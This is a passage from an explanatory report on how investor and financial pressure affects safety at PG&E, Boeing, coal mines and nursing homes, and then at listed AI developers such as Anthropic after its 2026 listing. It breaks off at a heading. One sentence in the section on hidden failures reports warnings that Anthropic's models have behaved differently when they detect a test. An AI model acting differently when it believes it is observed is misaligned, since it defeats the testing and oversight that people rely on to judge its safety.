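PG&E's equipment problems continued after the Camp Fire. In October 2019 a cable failed on another of its transmission towers, at the origin of the Kincade Fire (California Public Utilities Commission). The 2022 Mosquito Fire burned 76,788 acres and destroyed 78 structures but killed nobody, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Incident Investigation Report* (2025).

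The share of wildfire costs that falls on shareholders has varied. In December 2019 PG&E agreed not to charge customers for $1.625 billion of wildfire-related spending, including the $225 million for inspecting transmission lines. It also promised $50 million of shareholders' money for measures such as independent safety audits and training for tree crews. For the Kincade Fire and the Dixie Fire of 2021, it has instead started a proceeding to recover its costs from customers (PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery Proceeding*). Utilities might struggle to raise money if they had to bear the cost of every fire, including those that careful management could not prevent. But if regulators let PG&E recover the cost of fires it could have prevented, its shareholders will have less reason to pay for prevention.

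## Statistical studies of financial pressure, stock listing and safety

Boeing, PG&E and seven railroads are too few companies to show whether financial pressure usually makes a business less safe. Economists have studied the question across hundreds or thousands of companies. Most of their studies use counts of employee injuries, because US law requires many employers to log them. Several studies found more injuries at companies under financial pressure, but one of the largest found fewer at companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

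### Pressure to meet earnings forecasts

Stock analysts forecast each company's quarterly profit, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast even slightly. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after it missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

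Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether this pressure harms workers. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 companies. They assumed a company was under pressure if it met its forecast or beat it by at most two cents a share, because earlier research had found that such companies manipulate their earnings more often.

The median workplace at these companies had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12 percent in their summary for CLS Blue Sky Blog. Among companies that only just met their forecasts, injury rates were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending and where each employee produced more. Both results fit the theory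 that managers cut safety work that investors cannot see, although discretionary spending covers much more than safety.

Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure itself, which is the main weakness of their study. A company may barely meet analysts' forecasts because managers pushed employees harder, or because the forecasts were accurate. A company that narrowly missed may have been under equal pressure, yet they counted it in the comparison group. Demanding managers might also meet their targets and overwork their employees whether or not analysts followed the company.

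The effect was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts, since agencies may reject bidders with poor safety records. Boeing has strong unions and large government contracts, so its factory workers may have been better protected than the average result suggests, though these protections do much less for airline passengers.

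Some of the follow-up studies that UCLA Anderson Review lists deal with harm to outsiders. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that US companies released 15 percent more toxic pollution when they were close to missing a forecast. Liu and colleagues (2021) found higher emissions at Chinese state-owned companies under earnings pressure. Government ownership is therefore not enough to prevent the problem if managers still have to meet a profit target.

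### Shortage of cash and heavy debt

A company may also neglect safety because it lacks money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw 2016) covers 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, a typical amount of variation in the sample, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher.

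These estimates compare each workplace with itself at other times, so they do not simply reflect dangerous factories' tendency to borrow more. But something else, such as bad management, may raise both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this result as strong evidence of cause and effect.

They got closer to a causal test by looking at three events that suddenly changed how much cash companies had. In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The financial crisis hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due in 2008. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. Together, the tests suggest that a typical increase in cash flow reduces injuries by 8 to 12 percent. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces owned by 19 oil producers. But the three events affected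 largely different companies, so something else is unlikely to explain all three results.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it used a small sample and did not adjust for lasting differences between companies. Inspectors may also miss some of the spending cuts that lead to injuries.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found fewer injuries at companies that paid larger dividends, which they interpret as a sign that a company has cash to spare. This is evidence against the idea that every dollar paid to shareholders comes out of the safety budget. It does not prove that payouts are harmless, because a prosperous company can afford both dividends and safety, and a company that pays out its cash in good years has less to spend on safety in bad ones.

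Financial pressure may also put customers at risk. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to bankruptcy, were more likely to recall their products and had more frequent and more severe recalls. But recalls are a flawed measure of safety because they depend on a company's willingness to admit a defect. A count of recalls would not have included the faulty sensor alert that Boeing did not tell airlines about before the first 737 MAX crash.

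The aviation studies are of airlines. Rose (1990) and Dionne and colleagues (1997), both cited by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. Dionne and colleagues also found some effect of debt, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. These studies have the advantage of measuring accidents rather than minor injuries, but they cover few companies. A struggling airline may also differ from a profitable one in its routes or the age of its aircraft, and an airline's problems with maintenance and training differ from a manufacturer's problems with design.

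Lenders, like shareholders, can push a company to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*, a 2023 working paper, examined companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives lenders more power over how a business is run. It found that workplace safety got worse after the lenders intervened.

### Listed and private companies

In *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, Liang, Qi and colleagues (2023) found lower workplace injury rates at listed companies than at private ones, which is evidence against the idea that the stock market itself makes companies careless. Listed companies averaged 7.9 injuries per 100 employees and private ones 8.4, according to the paper's online appendix. When the researchers compared the same workplaces under listed and private ownership, allowing for size and debt, the injury rate was about 15 percent lower under listed ownership.

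Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to outside scrutiny. Journalists write more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators inspect these companies more often outside the normal schedule and fine them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. This is good evidence that press coverage contributes to the difference, because a factory's safety record rarely causes a newspaper to close.

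The size of the benefit is uncertain, though its direction is more reliable. Companies choose whether to list, and those that do may have been safer anyway. A test in the appendix, meant to correct for this choice, put the reduction in injuries from listing at about 62 percent, which is hard to believe. In the same data, companies with more debt generally had more injuries, much as Cohn and Wardlaw had found.

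The evidence from coal mining is much less favourable to listing. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (2021), Gilje and Wittry studied 4,257 US mines, some of which passed from private to listed ownership when a listed company bought them or their owner sold shares to the public. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and classify each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. After a mine came under listed ownership, violations in the category least likely to cause an accident rose by 57 percent, but those in the more likely categories did not rise significantly. Deaths rose by 0.097 per mine per year, more than four times the sample's average of 0.022. Output per hour of work rose by 13 percent.

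These changes happened when coal prices were falling. At such times, shareholders find it hard to tell whether low profits come from bad luck or bad management, so managers have more reason to put output first. This fits well with Stein's theory, which also depends on investors being unable to see why earnings changed. Violations rose most at the mines whose productivity grew most, which suggests that managers were sacrificing safety to raise output.

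The estimate for deaths is too large to apply to every mine with a listed owner. Such mines account for 22 percent of the 21,538 yearly observations, so an extra 0.097 deaths in each would total about 460. The whole sample had about 470 deaths, including those at private mines. The estimate could still be right for the mines that changed owners, but only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed, and a new owner may bring new managers and methods as well as new shareholders.

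Gilje and Wittry also estimated whether shareholders gained from the extra production. The extra coal was worth about $3.2 million a year at an average mine, while the extra deaths could be expected to cost shareholders about $3.1 million a year through falls in the share price. The first figure counts all the added sales as profit, so shareholders may well have lost money. If so, the managers' behavior was closer to shortsightedness than to risking other people's lives for profit.

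More public information may also make coal mines safer. Christensen and colleagues (2017), cited by Gilje and Wittry, found that safety improved and productivity fell after a US law required listed mine owners to include their safety records in financial reports. In Qi's *Building a safer future?*, a researcher from the more favorable study of listing accepts that market pressure may make managers short-sighted, but thinks that the media and regulators can offset it. Listed companies may therefore be safest where outsiders can easily see what goes wrong.

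### Private-equity buyouts

Private-equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. When a fund buys a listed company, analysts stop publishing quarterly forecasts for it, but its debt usually rises.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied 244 listed companies that private equity funds bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries at these companies fell by 11 to 15 percent relative to similar workplaces. The decline began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. It was smaller at companies that took on more debt, so the benefits of new ownership seem to have outweighed the harm from borrowing.

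Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed, or whose large investors had traded their shares often, which suggests that escaping short-term market pressure may have helped. A 2018 draft by Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw stated this link more firmly and reported no similar decline at already private companies. By 2020 they called any such conclusion speculative, because these measures could reflect other differences between the companies. Executives they interviewed also gave other reasons for the decline, including closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business.

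The improvement does not contradict the lower injury rate at listed companies, because private companies can differ greatly. A family business that has always been private may have little outside scrutiny and few safety specialists. When a fund buys a large company, the new owner is demanding, collects detailed information and may want a clean record before selling.

Lower injury rates do not prove that buyouts are safe for everyone. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that private-equity ownership of US nursing homes raised the death rate among short-stay patients by 11 percent. According to the working-paper version, the data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private-equity funds bought 1,674.

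A simpler comparison showed an increase of only about 2 percent. The researchers thought this understated the harm, because the homes began admitting healthier patients after a buyout. To correct for this, they used the fact that patients tend to choose a nearby home, and compared people who lived closer to a fund-owned home with people who lived farther away. The method works only if living near such a home has no other effect on survival, but it removes much of the distortion caused by homes choosing their patients.

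After the buyouts, nursing assistants spent 3 percent fewer hours with each patient. The homes also paid more rent and over 200 percent more interest. The researchers could not fully correct for how funds chose which homes to buy. The study also compares funds with other private owners, not with listed companies, so it is better evidence about strong profit incentives than about the stock market.

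Those incentives are more dangerous in nursing homes because patients cannot easily judge the quality of care and the government supplies about 75 percent of the homes' revenue, so an owner who provides poor care may lose few customers. Gandhi and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that private-equity ownership improved nurse staffing where homes had many competitors and worsened it where they had few. Airline passengers likewise can't inspect an aircraft's software, and airlines have only two large manufacturers to choose from.

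### Activist investors

Meyer-Doyle and co-authors (2022) studied whether activist campaigns by large investment institutions harm employees. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Shareholder Activism*, they found more injuries and illness, heavier workloads and more safety violations at the targeted companies. The effect was weaker where the board was politically liberal, which suggests that directors can resist some of the pressure.

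Activists often target companies that are doing badly, where managers might have cut costs anyway. The result is still useful evidence to set against Norfolk Southern, a single case in which the accident rate fell after an activist campaign.

Activist hedge funds may also change what a company researches. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Hedge Fund Activism Contributes to the Retreat from Corporate Science* describes research showing that companies targeted by hedge funds move from scientific research toward commercial projects. Scientific discoveries take years to pay off and often help competitors, so investors have less reason to fund them. Basic safety research has the same disadvantages, but the researchers measured science in general.

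### Three different kinds of pressure

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies disappears when listing, earnings pressure and shortage of cash are treated separately. For example, a listed company with plenty of cash can still be under pressure to meet analysts' earnings forecasts, which a private company does not face even when it is short of cash and close to bankruptcy.

| Pressure | Main findings | At Boeing |
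|---|---|---|
| Being listed | Fewer injuries on average, but more deaths at coal mines | Listed since 1934 |
| Having to meet earnings forecasts | More injuries and more pollution | Brought forward airlines' payments to beat forecasts |
| Being short of cash or deep in debt | More injuries, recalls and airline accidents | Cash was tight in 2011 and again from 2019 |

Stock listing alone cannot explain a change at Boeing after 1997, because the company had already been listed for six decades. A cash shortage does not fit the 2016 redesign of MCAS either, because Boeing had plenty of cash that year. Earnings pressure fits that period better.

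Debt is more relevant to the door-plug accident than to the crashes, because by 2023 Boeing owed far more than it had before them. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that financial policies that make a later cash shortage more likely may have the hidden effect of raising the risk of injuries. This gives critics of buybacks a better argument than the claim that payouts took money from safety in the same year. But investigators have not established that more cash would have prevented the accident.

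### Why injury counts can miss disasters

The most common workplace injuries are sprains, bruises, cuts and fractures, often from falls, overexertion or contact with objects. An employer can prevent many of them with better floors and lifting equipment, but these measures don't prevent explosions or correct design flaws.

Suppose a chemical plant has 40 injuries a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion each year. Its managers start a campaign against falls but put off replacing worn valves. Injuries drop to 36 a year while the chance of an explosion triples. The plant still has a 97 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion, so its record will probably look better than before.

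Something similar may have happened in the coal mines. Gilje and Wittry found that deaths rose under listed ownership, but that injuries did not differ significantly between listed and private owners after adjusting for other differences. A researcher who had counted only injuries would have concluded that listing made no difference. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 employees. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

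Workplace injuries and disasters can share causes. Tired, poorly trained workers are more likely both to hurt themselves and to leave bolts out of an aircraft, so the injury studies are probably more relevant to the door-plug accident than to MCAS. Caskey and Ozel left banks and other financial companies out of their sample because office workers are seldom injured. An engineering office could likewise skip a vital safety analysis without recording any more injuries among its staff.

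Disasters are usually too rare for researchers to measure the effect of financial pressure on them directly. Suppose one company in 1,000 has a disaster each year and financial pressure raises that risk by 12 percent, the same as the increase in injuries. To detect the difference reliably, researchers would need two groups with more than a million company-years each. Caskey and Ozel's 868 companies provide at most 8,680 company-years over a decade, in which about nine disasters would be expected. Finding no link in a sample of that size would be almost no evidence that financial pressure was harmless.

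## How investor pressure on an AI developer differs from pressure on Boeing

Boeing, PG&E and the railroads were mature businesses whose investors mostly wanted cash or wider profit margins. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and people who buy its shares are paying for growth. Shareholder pressure could therefore make the company less safe in a different way, because its managers can please investors far more by releasing models early and keeping up with rivals than by trimming the safety budget.

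### Who applies the Boeing lesson to AI

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) in the week Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud. It called Boeing's conduct "a tragic example of how easily profit can trump safety". The center thought AI executives were very likely sincere about risk but would be tempted to take shortcuts as launch dates approached, and that the shortcuts could become habits. This argument is close to Rasmussen's theory of drift and does not depend on buybacks or dividends.

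Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, also use the 737 MAX as an example. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply to readers who expect reckless AI companies to fail. They point out that Boeing and Volkswagen both cut corners to get products to market cheaper and sooner, and both are still among the largest companies in their industries.

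These arguments rely on the better-documented part of the Boeing story. Boeing hurried to match the A320neo, and its employees played down MCAS to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Both facts would be true even if the 1997 merger and the buybacks had not affected safety.

Commentators on the 2026 listings worry about pressure from the stock market. Futurism quoted the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, who said that slowing the release of new models was "already going to be hard" because of the money AI companies had raised, and would get much harder once index funds and retirees owned the shares. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that if safety decisions hurt profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press the company. Fortune reported that OpenAI,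 Anthropic's main rival, has put off its own listing because some things it wants to do "are likely easier as a private company", though those things may not involve safety.

Others doubt that a listing makes an AI developer less safe. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), a law-journal article, argues that share offerings force AI developers to disclose more about their economics than any private funding round did. Liang and colleagues found that listed companies have fewer workplace injuries, and such scrutiny probably helps explain why. But revenue and costs are much easier to disclose than a model's dangers.

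Staying private also gives limited protection from investor pressure. OpenAI was unlisted in November 2023, when its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. The episode shows that investors can influence who runs an AI company even when its shares are not publicly traded. It is not a clear case of investors overruling a safety decision, because an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than a safety dispute.

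### A company that takes in cash

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
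| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144 percent | 47 percent |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19 percent | 15 percent |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. Its operating loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The adjusted margin leaves out that charge and stock-based pay.

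While Boeing gave shareholders most of the growth in its cash, Anthropic has been collecting cash from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. NPR reported that the listing raised another $81.3 billion and a private share sale $26 billion. Anthropic told investors that it would not pay dividends soon (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors*, 2026). Critics therefore can't argue, as they do about Boeing, that payouts are taking money away from safety.

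At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third quarter's rate with no revenue.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the payments are spread over roughly two decades. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud spending regardless of how much customers use its models, while many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

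These commitments work somewhat like debt, which several studies associate with more injuries and product recalls. The immediate pressure on Anthropic is to sell more. If sales stalled for long, it could also face the cash shortage those studies describe, which would give its managers a stronger reason to cut costs.

### What a six-week delay would cost

Anthropic's share price rests mainly on profits that investors expect years from now. At the third quarter's rate, its adjusted operating profit would be about $10 billion a year. A price of 20 times that profit would make the company worth about $200 billion, but investors valued it at more than $1 trillion when it listed. About four-fifths of its value therefore depends on future growth.

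Suppose an AI developer is worth $1 trillion and investors discount future profit at 12 percent a year. If a safety delay moves all its future profit back by six weeks, its value falls by about 1.4 percent (0.12 × 6/52), or $14 billion. If rivals also take 5 percent of its market during the delay and keep it, every future year's profit is 5 percent lower, and that permanent loss of customers takes a further $50 billion off its value.

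Cost-cutting matters more at a mature company. If investors pay 20 times earnings, a permanent saving of $1 billion a year adds about $20 billion to the company's value, a 10 percent gain for a company worth $200 billion. At the AI developer's 12 percent discount rate, the same saving is worth about $8 billion, less than 1 percent of its value. The developer would have to save $6 billion a year permanently to gain as much as it would by keeping that 5 percent of the market.

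A real delay would probably cost less than $14 billion. The developer could still sell its older models, and holding back one model is unlikely to delay all future profit by the full six weeks. Lost customers may also return. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, after users disliked several of its models and were impressed by a rival's. Prediction markets implied that the company's value fell by about 4 percent on the news, though traders already knew of the trouble. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up the next quarter.

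The simple calculation may also be too low. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. If a model has 26 weeks before a rival replaces it, a six-week delay removes almost a quarter of its selling time. Anthropic's business plan also depends on using AI to speed up its own research, and in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A developer that believes a small lead will grow by itself has much more reason to fear a delay.

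A delay could also have a large effect on a single quarter. If one had pushed Anthropic's growth back six weeks, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion instead of $17 billion. The company could tell investors that it had slowed for safety, but they would find it hard to check whether demand had also weakened. Stein's model centers on the same difficulty, but with earnings instead of revenue growth.

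Boeing's fear of losing its market is a better precedent for AI than its buybacks are. The closest parallel is its decision in 2011 to put new engines on the 737, when it was losing customers to Airbus. But airlines that ordered the 737 MAX waited years for delivery, whereas many of Anthropic's customers could move their work to a rival almost immediately.

### SpaceX and Alphabet

Anthropic is only one kind of listed AI developer, meaning a company that builds frontier AI models and whose shares, or whose parent's shares, trade on a stock exchange. Another is xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which the rocket and satellite company SpaceX absorbed before going public in June 2026. The law professor Stavros Gadinis compares xAI's incentives with Anthropic's in *Berkeley Law professor* (2026). xAI relies heavily on advertising inside conversations with its chatbot, Grok, so it earns more when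 people talk to Grok for longer, and Gadinis argues that a less constrained chatbot is more engaging. Investors who want higher revenue from such a company could push it to loosen its limits on what the model will do, even if they don't care when the next model is released.

SpaceX also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which pays it $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs to May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital. SpaceX can therefore gain from Anthropic's growth as well as from Grok's. Investors can also change their minds quickly about a growth company. By 9 July, SpaceX's shares were well below the high of their debut, though still above the offer price, Forkast reported.

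Alphabet's managers should find a late model easier to accept than Anthropic's would, unless they think rival chatbots threaten Google's search business too. Google's advertising business can support its Gemini models, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, which gives Alphabet AI income that doesn't depend on customers choosing Gemini. If AI models made up a fifth of a company's value, delaying all profit from them by six weeks would lower the company's value by only about 0.3 percent.

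### Standards and certification

Boeing broke safety rules that existed before the crashes, and investigators could compare MCAS with them. AI developers largely write their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out how the company assesses and limits dangerous capabilities. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). The board and an independent trust must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates the risk anyway.

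An AI developer's safety standard can fall when its rivals become more reckless. This has no counterpart in aviation, where Boeing could not have defended MCAS by saying that Airbus's software was just as dangerous.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the FAA. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy complained that AI safety, unlike aviation safety, was not legislated in the United States and that the government's AI Safety Institute could not require companies to test their models. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's own employees was a serious weakness, but the agency still had to approve the aircraft. Without such a regulator, an AI developer decides for itself when a model is ready, and its rivals can release theirs as soon as they like.

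Safety delays would cost each AI developer less if one certifier tested them all. In the worked example, a developer that delays alone loses about $63 billion from postponed profit and lost customers. If every developer had to pass the same tests and wait equally long, none would lose market share to the others, and the delay would cost at most $14 billion. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a promise by the company to admit outside evaluators, but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry did.

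### Harm to outsiders and hidden failures

The 737 MAX crashes killed the people on board, but an AI accident could harm many more people who never used the product. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any one insurer, and perhaps all insurers together, could pay for (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

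This is Shavell's problem on a much larger scale. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and wipe out a developer worth $1 trillion, and a six-week delay for more testing would lower the chance of the accident by one percentage point. The delay would save society an expected $100 billion but save shareholders only $10 billion, which is less than the $14 billion they would lose from the delay even if no customers left. Even a perfectly patient owner would refuse it. Paying managers for long-run results might have helped at Boeing, where short-sightedness or bad judgment fits the evidence best, but it would not correct this gap between shareholders' losses and society's.

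Dangerous failures may also be harder to see than a plane crash. Customers notice quickly when a model writes bad code, so concern for reputation should protect everyday reliability better than it protects against hidden flaws in an airliner. It offers much less protection against a rare catastrophe. Gadinis points to Anthropic's own warnings that its monitoring does not cover every use, that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code, and that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test. Boeing's engineers did not face that last problem when testing MCAS in a simulator.

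### Whether safety helps to sell the product

Gadinis makes the best commercial case against the analogy. Anthropic's biggest clients are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers, and it sells them trust and predictability. Usage fees from business customers made up roughly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn. If these customers would leave after a safety failure, investors who want growth have a reason to want safety too. This is Klein and Leffler's argument, and it applies better to Anthropic than to Boeing because Anthropic's customers can easily change suppliers.

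But customers pay for the kinds of safety that help them. A bank wants a model that follows instructions and keeps its data private. It gains little from the developer's work to stop others from using the model to design a biological weapon, and may be annoyed if the safeguards block its legitimate requests.

Anthropic's founders gave an example of this conflict in their letter to investors, writing that the company had withheld its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". They were selling shares partly on the company's reputation for care, so they had reason to stress the sacrifice. Still, if their account is right, safety did not pay for itself in the short run. Mowshowitz, however, thought the rest of the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

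### Who could accept a delay

Employees at AI companies probably have more power than Boeing's did, because their skills are scarce and rivals want to hire them. OpenAI's staff helped reverse their board's decision to fire Sam Altman within four days. Boeing's engineers and machinists had unions and could strike, but many feared retaliation if they reported a hazard.

However, AI employees can also be large shareholders. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR, or about $44 million each on average, though the total may include the founders' stakes. An employee with $44 million in shares would lose $2.2 million if the price fell 5 percent. Staff who believe a release is dangerous may still object, but the listing has made their financial reason to stay quiet more visible.

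Outside shareholders have little direct control over Anthropic. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. An activist fund could not replace the board as Pershing Square did at Canadian Pacific. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people. Gadinis notes that a Delaware court confirmed this duty in July 2026 and held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on shareholders' wealth.

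This gives Anthropic's directors more freedom to accept a delay than Boeing's had, but does not oblige them to use it. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*). The seven founders can also dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. Tallarita therefore thinks founders and employees could join forces against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

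The founders' votes also protect Anthropic from a takeover, one of the threats that make managers shortsighted in Stein's theory. But the founders still have reasons to care about the current share price, because the company may need to sell more shares to pay for computing and each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

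To test such promises, Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, the board should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including its effect on computing bills, customers and pay. For the $1 trillion company in the example, delaying all profit by 90 days would cost about $30 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to survive that, but it is less clear whether the people who control it would accept the loss while a rival released its own model.

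## How AI developers have acted under commercial pressure

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its investors might have been expected to dislike the delay. The same questions can be asked about this decision and those of other AI developers: what did the company decide, what did it give up, and did investors, rivals or regulators drive the decision?

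### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January so it would have time to protect the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior matches human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

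Besides delaying the release of its next model, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The second group alone is about 2 percent of its employees. Anthropic will also try out a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

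No regulator is known to have ordered any of this, and competition discouraged it, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics did put pressure on Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the listing, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to look careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that many recruits chose the company because of a particular responsible practice, and that rivals became more interested in the practice after hearing this from candidates who had turned them down. A delay that helps attract scarce researchers may offset part of its commercial cost.

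It is also unclear whether Anthropic was a listed company when it made this decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus had already mentioned delaying the pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft of the weights. If that was the same delay, Anthropic chose it before it had any public shareholders, though it knew it soon would.

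### Why the share price rose

Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9 percent at $106.45. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45 percent (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). Anthropic's market value grew by about $190 billion in a day, to $1.42 trillion (정, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, 2026). The simple calculation for a six-week delay implied a fall of up to 1.4 percent, even if no customers left.

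Some commentators concluded that investors had rewarded caution. But Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, attributed the rally to weekend rumors that Anthropic had broken RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. The real result, published that evening, was much smaller. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic had slightly weakened the mathematics behind two standards designed to resist future quantum computers and saw no risk to today's security.

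The encryption story clearly moved the market that day. Shares in four large cybersecurity companies rose 8 to 12 percent, which a delay in training one AI model would not explain. More than half of Anthropic's gain also came after the market opened, when traders already knew about the delay. But the rumors may not explain the whole rise, because the shares held their value on Tuesday morning, after traders had learned the truth.

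Anthropic's shares also moved a great deal without any such announcement. On the morning of 24 November they were down 9 percent, below their $83 IPO price (Moadel 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). On Friday 27 November, the last trading day before Amodei's announcement, they rose 11 percent. Some of Monday's buyers may simply have thought the shares were cheap.

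If unrelated news typically moves the shares by 10 percent a day and a safety delay lowers them by 1.4 percent, a researcher would need about 400 such announcements to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level ((2.8 × 10 / 1.4)² = 400). From one announcement, the researcher can rule out a collapse in the share price but can't tell whether investors liked, disliked or ignored the delay.

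### How much the delay slows Anthropic down

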